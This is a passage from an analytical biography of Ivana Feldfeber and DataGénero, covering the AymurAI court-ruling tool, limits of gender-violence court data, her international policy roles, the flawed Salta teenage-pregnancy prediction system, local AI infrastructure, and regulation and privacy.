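Oberá is in Misiones, so Casas and the directory may be referring to the same court, and different translations could explain why the Costa Rican office is listed differently. But Chubut is the only user that clearly appears in both Casas's list and the directory's, and none of the sources distinguishes between trying the program and using it every day.

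Marianela Ciolfi Felice gives the largest number, writing on her KTH staff page, which she updated in 2026, that AymurAI runs on more than 2,500 computers in Argentina. That shows how widely the software is available, but not how many people use it. In Buenos Aires, it is an icon on the judiciary's virtual desktop that some people may never click.

In July 2026 the committee backed a survey of which AI tools the city's criminal courts use, according to the Consejo de la Magistratura de la CABA's *Acta de la reunión del 14 de julio de 2026* (2026). The survey may produce better figures. At the same meeting, two judges from outside the city presented AVERAGE and JPG+, which also process court documents with a gender perspective. The tools will compete with AymurAI if the committee approves them.

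### Violence that never reaches a court

AymurAI can find only what is in a ruling. If a woman never reports her partner, or the case ends before a judge decides anything, she will not be in the data. Court 10's records contain very few complaints of sexual violence, so someone who treated the data as representative of the city would wrongly conclude that such violence was rare.

The A+ Alliance explains that the database marks a case as gender-based violence when the judge has put it in that category. If the judge doesn't recognise the pattern, the case won't be marked, however accurate the software is. A rise in the figures could therefore mean more violence, more reporting or better-trained judges. The data could also be very useful for studying the judges, for example by showing whether two courts classify similar cases very differently.

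The A+ Alliance hopes that machine learning will one day use such data to identify patterns that lead to femicide. Feldfeber made a similar case for collecting the data, telling SciDev.Net that there is plenty of data on femicides, but that "we need to know what happens before". Court 10's records of threats and minor injuries are suitable for this. But finding out which of those cases end in a killing would require linking them to later murder cases, which is difficult because the rulings are anonymised.

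Feldfeber told SciDev.Net that AymurAI "does not solve violence" but makes violence and inequality visible, so that the government and civil society can act. She also sees it as evidence against people who say that gender-based violence doesn't exist or that the reports are false. Thousands of rulings are strong evidence that the violence exists, but weaker evidence against the claim that reports are false, because finding out how many are false would mean following complaints from the start, including those that never led to a ruling.

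## International roles, public positions and present work, 2022 to 2026

### Policy work and talks abroad

While her team was building AymurAI, Feldfeber also began working on AI policy outside Argentina. She joined the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US non-profit that trains people in AI policy and compares national policies. CAIDP's *Fall 2022 Research Group* lists her as a team leader in a group of more than 162 people, only 14 of them from Latin America. She had probably taken CAIDP's policy training herself, since eighteen of its graduates had returned as team leaders. Later biographies describe her job as analysing AI policies in her region.

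DataGénero's page about the AymurAI team describes her as "a research fellow and team leader" at CAIDP, but CAIDP's separate list of research fellows for autumn 2022 does not include her. CAIDP included her again in spring 2023, along with several of the same team leaders, so she probably kept the same role. Most of her other biographies mention only the team leader post, which is the safer title.

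Feldfeber also belongs to the Feminist AI Research Network, through which AymurAI got its first funding. According to the A+ Alliance, the network aims to move from explaining why feminist AI is needed to doing applied research on how to build it. In 2022, DataGénero contributed a short chapter to a publication on a feminist AI research agenda for the region. It also gave talks that year at RightsCon and MozFest, two large gatherings on digital rights and the internet.

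Feldfeber's most prominent appearance was at the United Nations in March 2024, during the 68th session of the Commission on the Status of Women. UN Women's *Artificial Intelligence to advance gender equality* (2024) names five speakers for a three-hour discussion on 21 March, two of them from the Feminist AI Research Network. The speakers included Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who had helped uncover racist and misogynistic labels in widely used image datasets, and Paola Ricaurte, who coordinates the network's Latin American branch.

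A few days later, the A+ Alliance (2024) published a photograph of Feldfeber with Ricaurte and Caitlin Kraft-Buchman. The caption places them at the UN General Assembly, but the Commission is a separate body, so it would be wrong to say that Feldfeber addressed the Assembly.

UN Women's biography of Feldfeber also lists two roles without dates. She sat on the steering committee of FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and was a "core partner" of the Gender and Environment Data Alliance, although the partner may have been DataGénero rather than Feldfeber herself.

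Later in 2024 she spoke at the Digital Trust Summit. Her speaker biography from the law firm Mayer Brown describes her work with courts and governments but does not give the subject of her talk. She also wrote about AymurAI in *Latin America in a Glimpse 2024*, a collection on community and feminist AI from the digital rights group Derechos Digitales. The collection includes a contribution by Helena Suárez Val on media coverage of femicides in Uruguay.

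According to data.org's profile of Feldfeber, *Vanity Fair* "recently" featured her as an ethical leader of the new generation. The profile doesn't give the article's date, title or national edition, but it also mentions the UN talk, so the feature probably appeared around 2024. Her UN Women and Open Knowledge Foundation biographies don't mention the feature. Until someone finds the article, the claim should be credited to data.org.

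In 2025 the Paris Peace Forum listed AymurAI among the projects for the AI Action Summit in Paris. The entry describes the software and the observatory but does not show that Feldfeber spoke there. A few months later she presented AymurAI at KTH in Stockholm, during a five-week programme on feminist technology and technology for women's health. Digital Futures' *AI with a Purpose* (2025) quotes her as saying that the team had found "no data on the violence and inequalities". That is too strong, since Criminal Court 10 had been publishing its decisions since 2016, but the data were scattered and incomplete enough to justify building the software.

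### Against technological solutionism

Feldfeber gave the fullest account of her views to the Open Knowledge Foundation in mid-April, apparently in 2025. She criticised technological solutionism, the belief that new technology alone will solve social problems. She said technology can help people think about solutions, but human problems need human solutions. She thinks a few powerful people set the pace of technological change, and that their interests often have little to do with improving other people's lives. She called it "ridiculous" to expect more AI to solve climate change or hunger in the Global South.

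She also said there was no evidence that more technology makes humanity better off. There is a good deal of evidence against this claim. The World Health Organization estimated in 2024 that vaccines had saved 154 million lives in fifty years. Synthetic fertiliser and high-yield crops feed billions of people, and cheap solar panels have made it much easier to cut emissions. Feldfeber did not discuss these examples.

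Her narrower claim is easier to defend. A vaccine saves nobody until a health service delivers it, and people go hungry in countries that export food. Feldfeber's computer room at the food bank is a small example, because the donated machines were useless until she started teaching. But these examples show that technology needs institutions, not that it doesn't improve lives. AI has also become much more capable since she spoke, and it may well help with research on crops or energy, even if governments still have to decide who benefits.

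### The Salta pregnancy predictions

Feldfeber told the foundation that governments should of course understand technology, and gave the example of Salta, a province in northern Argentina. She said its government had used a Microsoft algorithm that supposedly predicted teenage pregnancies from factors such as education and access to clean water. She called this absurd and stigmatising. She said officials did not understand how the system worked and saw it as a "magic bullet" that would let them avoid providing comprehensive sex education.

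In 2018 the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that the system could identify by name and address, five or six years ahead, a girl who was 86 per cent "predestined" to become pregnant as a teenager. Microsoft argued that the system would warn the government about people at risk, so that officials could work on prevention.

The Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires examined the published method that year and found serious errors. The developers had tested the model on records nearly identical to some of those used to train it. A model can do well on such a test by memorising the answers, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would predict for girls outside the training data. The survey also recorded whether a girl was or had been pregnant, but not what happened to her years later, so it could not support a forecast five years ahead.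 Because pregnancy is a sensitive subject, some families had probably not answered truthfully.

These findings are more damaging than Feldfeber's own objection. It makes some sense to use access to clean water or schooling as a predictor, because both reflect poverty, and teenage pregnancy is more common among the poor. A province could reasonably use such figures to decide which neighbourhoods need a clinic. Making a list of individual girls is much harder to justify, because wrongly flagging a girl could stigmatise her, and a leak could expose girls on the list to anyone who wanted to take advantage of them.

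Feldfeber gave the interviewer no evidence that officials wanted to avoid sex education. The officials may simply have believed the accuracy figure. Ricaurte is also critical. She told TecScience, a magazine of the Tecnológico de Monterrey, that systems to prevent teenage pregnancy in Argentina and Brazil had served to police women's bodies. But she and Feldfeber work in the same network, so her criticism isn't independent support for Feldfeber's.

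The case supports Feldfeber's main point, that a government needs staff who can question a supplier. Someone who knew to ask how the developers had tested the model could have found the first error before the governor went on television.

### Free tools, local servers and two graphics cards

Feldfeber wants states to invest in their own servers and technical teams, and to use tools with no licence fee. She argues that anyone who wants governments to be more transparent cannot charge them for the tools to do it. She told the Open Knowledge Foundation that companies in some Central American countries charge very high fees for an analysis system, and that DataGénero had offered a free alternative. She accepts that others may copy the observatory's work without credit, and prefers that to governments depending on companies.

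Software with a free licence still costs money to install, repair and extend. Grants have paid for much of this work on AymurAI. A government could leave the code free and pay DataGénero or a local firm to maintain it, which would fit Feldfeber's aims and make the software less dependent on donors.

She also said that the idea that AI needs unattainable infrastructure had once frightened her team, but that "with two graphics cards you can run useful models". Whether this is true depends on the cards and the model. A model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, must fit in the cards' memory. With common compression, each parameter takes about half a byte, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 35 gigabytes. Two consumer cards with 24 gigabytes each can hold it, with some room left for the text it is processing.

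Two data-centre cards can hold larger models. OpenAI designed its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, to run on one card with 80 gigabytes. But the largest open-weight models have a trillion or more parameters and would need about 500 gigabytes even after compression. In 2026, two cards are therefore enough for a model that can summarise a ruling or suggest which names to hide, but not for the strongest open models. Two cards would also be slow if hundreds of court employees used them at once.

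AymurAI is poor evidence for the claim because its small model can run on an ordinary computer. This strengthens Feldfeber's broader point, since some useful public software needs no graphics card.

Daniel Yankelevich, a computer scientist at the Argentine policy organisation Fundar, agrees with Feldfeber about servers. He said in *Latin American women drive change in AI algorithms* that a system using a country's laws and confidential information must run locally. He also argued that a model for predicting how Argentines behave would differ greatly from one for Finns. A court doesn't make a foreign model less biased by moving it to a server in Buenos Aires. A poorly maintained local server can also leak, so local control protects privacy only when the state has the trained staff she asks for.

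### Rules, registers and privacy

Feldfeber wants regional regulation of AI, with universities and civil society taking part, because she thinks public decisions should not be left to companies. She did not say which body should make the rules. Latin America has no body like the European Union that could pass a binding law for the whole region, so countries would have to adopt similar laws separately or negotiate a treaty, which could take years. A province considering a system like Salta's could require an outside test much sooner.

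Feldfeber had earlier told Hewitt in *Pathways to Impact* that DataGénero was surveying how companies and governments in the region used AI, and that it found much of this use problematic. It wanted to build a register of where and how algorithms were used, and to use its own technology to find them. No finished register appears among the observatory's later projects. The survey of AI tools in criminal courts that the Buenos Aires judiciary's committee backed in July 2026 would be a modest official version of such a register.

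A register would be most useful if it recorded what each system is used to decide, which data it uses and who tested it. A list of names alone would not have revealed what was wrong in Salta. A government can publish a system's error rate without publishing its code, which could answer companies' objections about trade secrets.

Feldfeber also told Hewitt that she saw a growing tension between open data and privacy, because people want more and better data but also stronger laws to protect their own data. She expected the tension to be constant, something "we will have to learn to surf".

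Feldfeber's own project shows why there is no complete solution. A court can remove a woman's name from a ruling and still publish her age, nationality, education and relationship to the aggressor. These details are useful to researchers, but in a small neighbourhood a few of them together may identify her. The court can publish age bands instead of exact ages, or leave out rare combinations, but researchers then lose some of what they wanted to study. Feldfeber has not said how much detail she would have courts withhold.

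She also wants ordinary people to know more about technology, and would like to create a website that explains in simple language what they agree to when they use Instagram or WhatsApp. She told the Open Knowledge Foundation that some people fear AI because they don't know what it can and cannot do, while others believe everything they see online. She gave the examples of her grandmother, who trusts whatever arrives on WhatsApp, and teenagers who share deepfakes without realising the harm. Her lessons at the food bank had covered a similar subject, how to go online safely.

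### DataGénero in 2025 and 2026

In the same interview, Feldfeber described a core team of four women working full time and about ten other people who join for particular projects. AymurAI had five developers and some testers.

One project outside the courts collects data on election candidates to find out how close parties come to parity between women and men. Feldfeber gave no results from it. A 2017 Argentine law requires parties to alternate women and men on their lists for Congress, but men can still win more seats if they head most of the lists, because a party that wins only one seat gives it to its first candidate. The project will therefore be more useful if it records each candidate's place on the list as well as their gender.

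DataGénero's site also mentions work with the Paisajes Futuros project on collecting data about diversity and inclusion. The observatory took part in a conference organised by the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean and a university chair on AI and democracy. *Latin American women drive change in AI algorithms* reported in November 2025 that the team planned to add audio transcription to AymurAI. A reliable record of testimony could spare victims from having to describe the abuse repeatedly.

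García, rather than Feldfeber, wrote the observatory's main publication of 2026, a guide to official statistics. She distinguishes statistics "of" gender, which mostly compare women with men, from statistics "with a gender perspective", which are also used to examine how gender shapes what is being measured. She notes that Argentina, Ecuador and Uruguay offered more than two gender categories in the 2020 round of censuses, and that Canada in 2021 became the first country to include gender identity as a census variable. She also warns that indicators can show a gap without explaining its cause. The guide reviews existing practice without presenting new data, and is a practical continuation of DataGénero's early campaign against binary records.

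The guide lists García as general director, the title she already had in 2023, and an undated data.org profile, *Mailen Garcia*, lists her as director. The posts of general and executive director seem to have existed side by side since 2023, so neither title means she has replaced Feldfeber.

The Open Knowledge Foundation still called Feldfeber executive director in spring 2025, and Digital Futures called her CEO that May. The SciDev.Net article of 18 November 2025 calls her the observatory's founder, which doesn't show whether she still held the post. She is probably still executive director, since there is no sign that she has left, but the last dated evidence for the title is from 2025.
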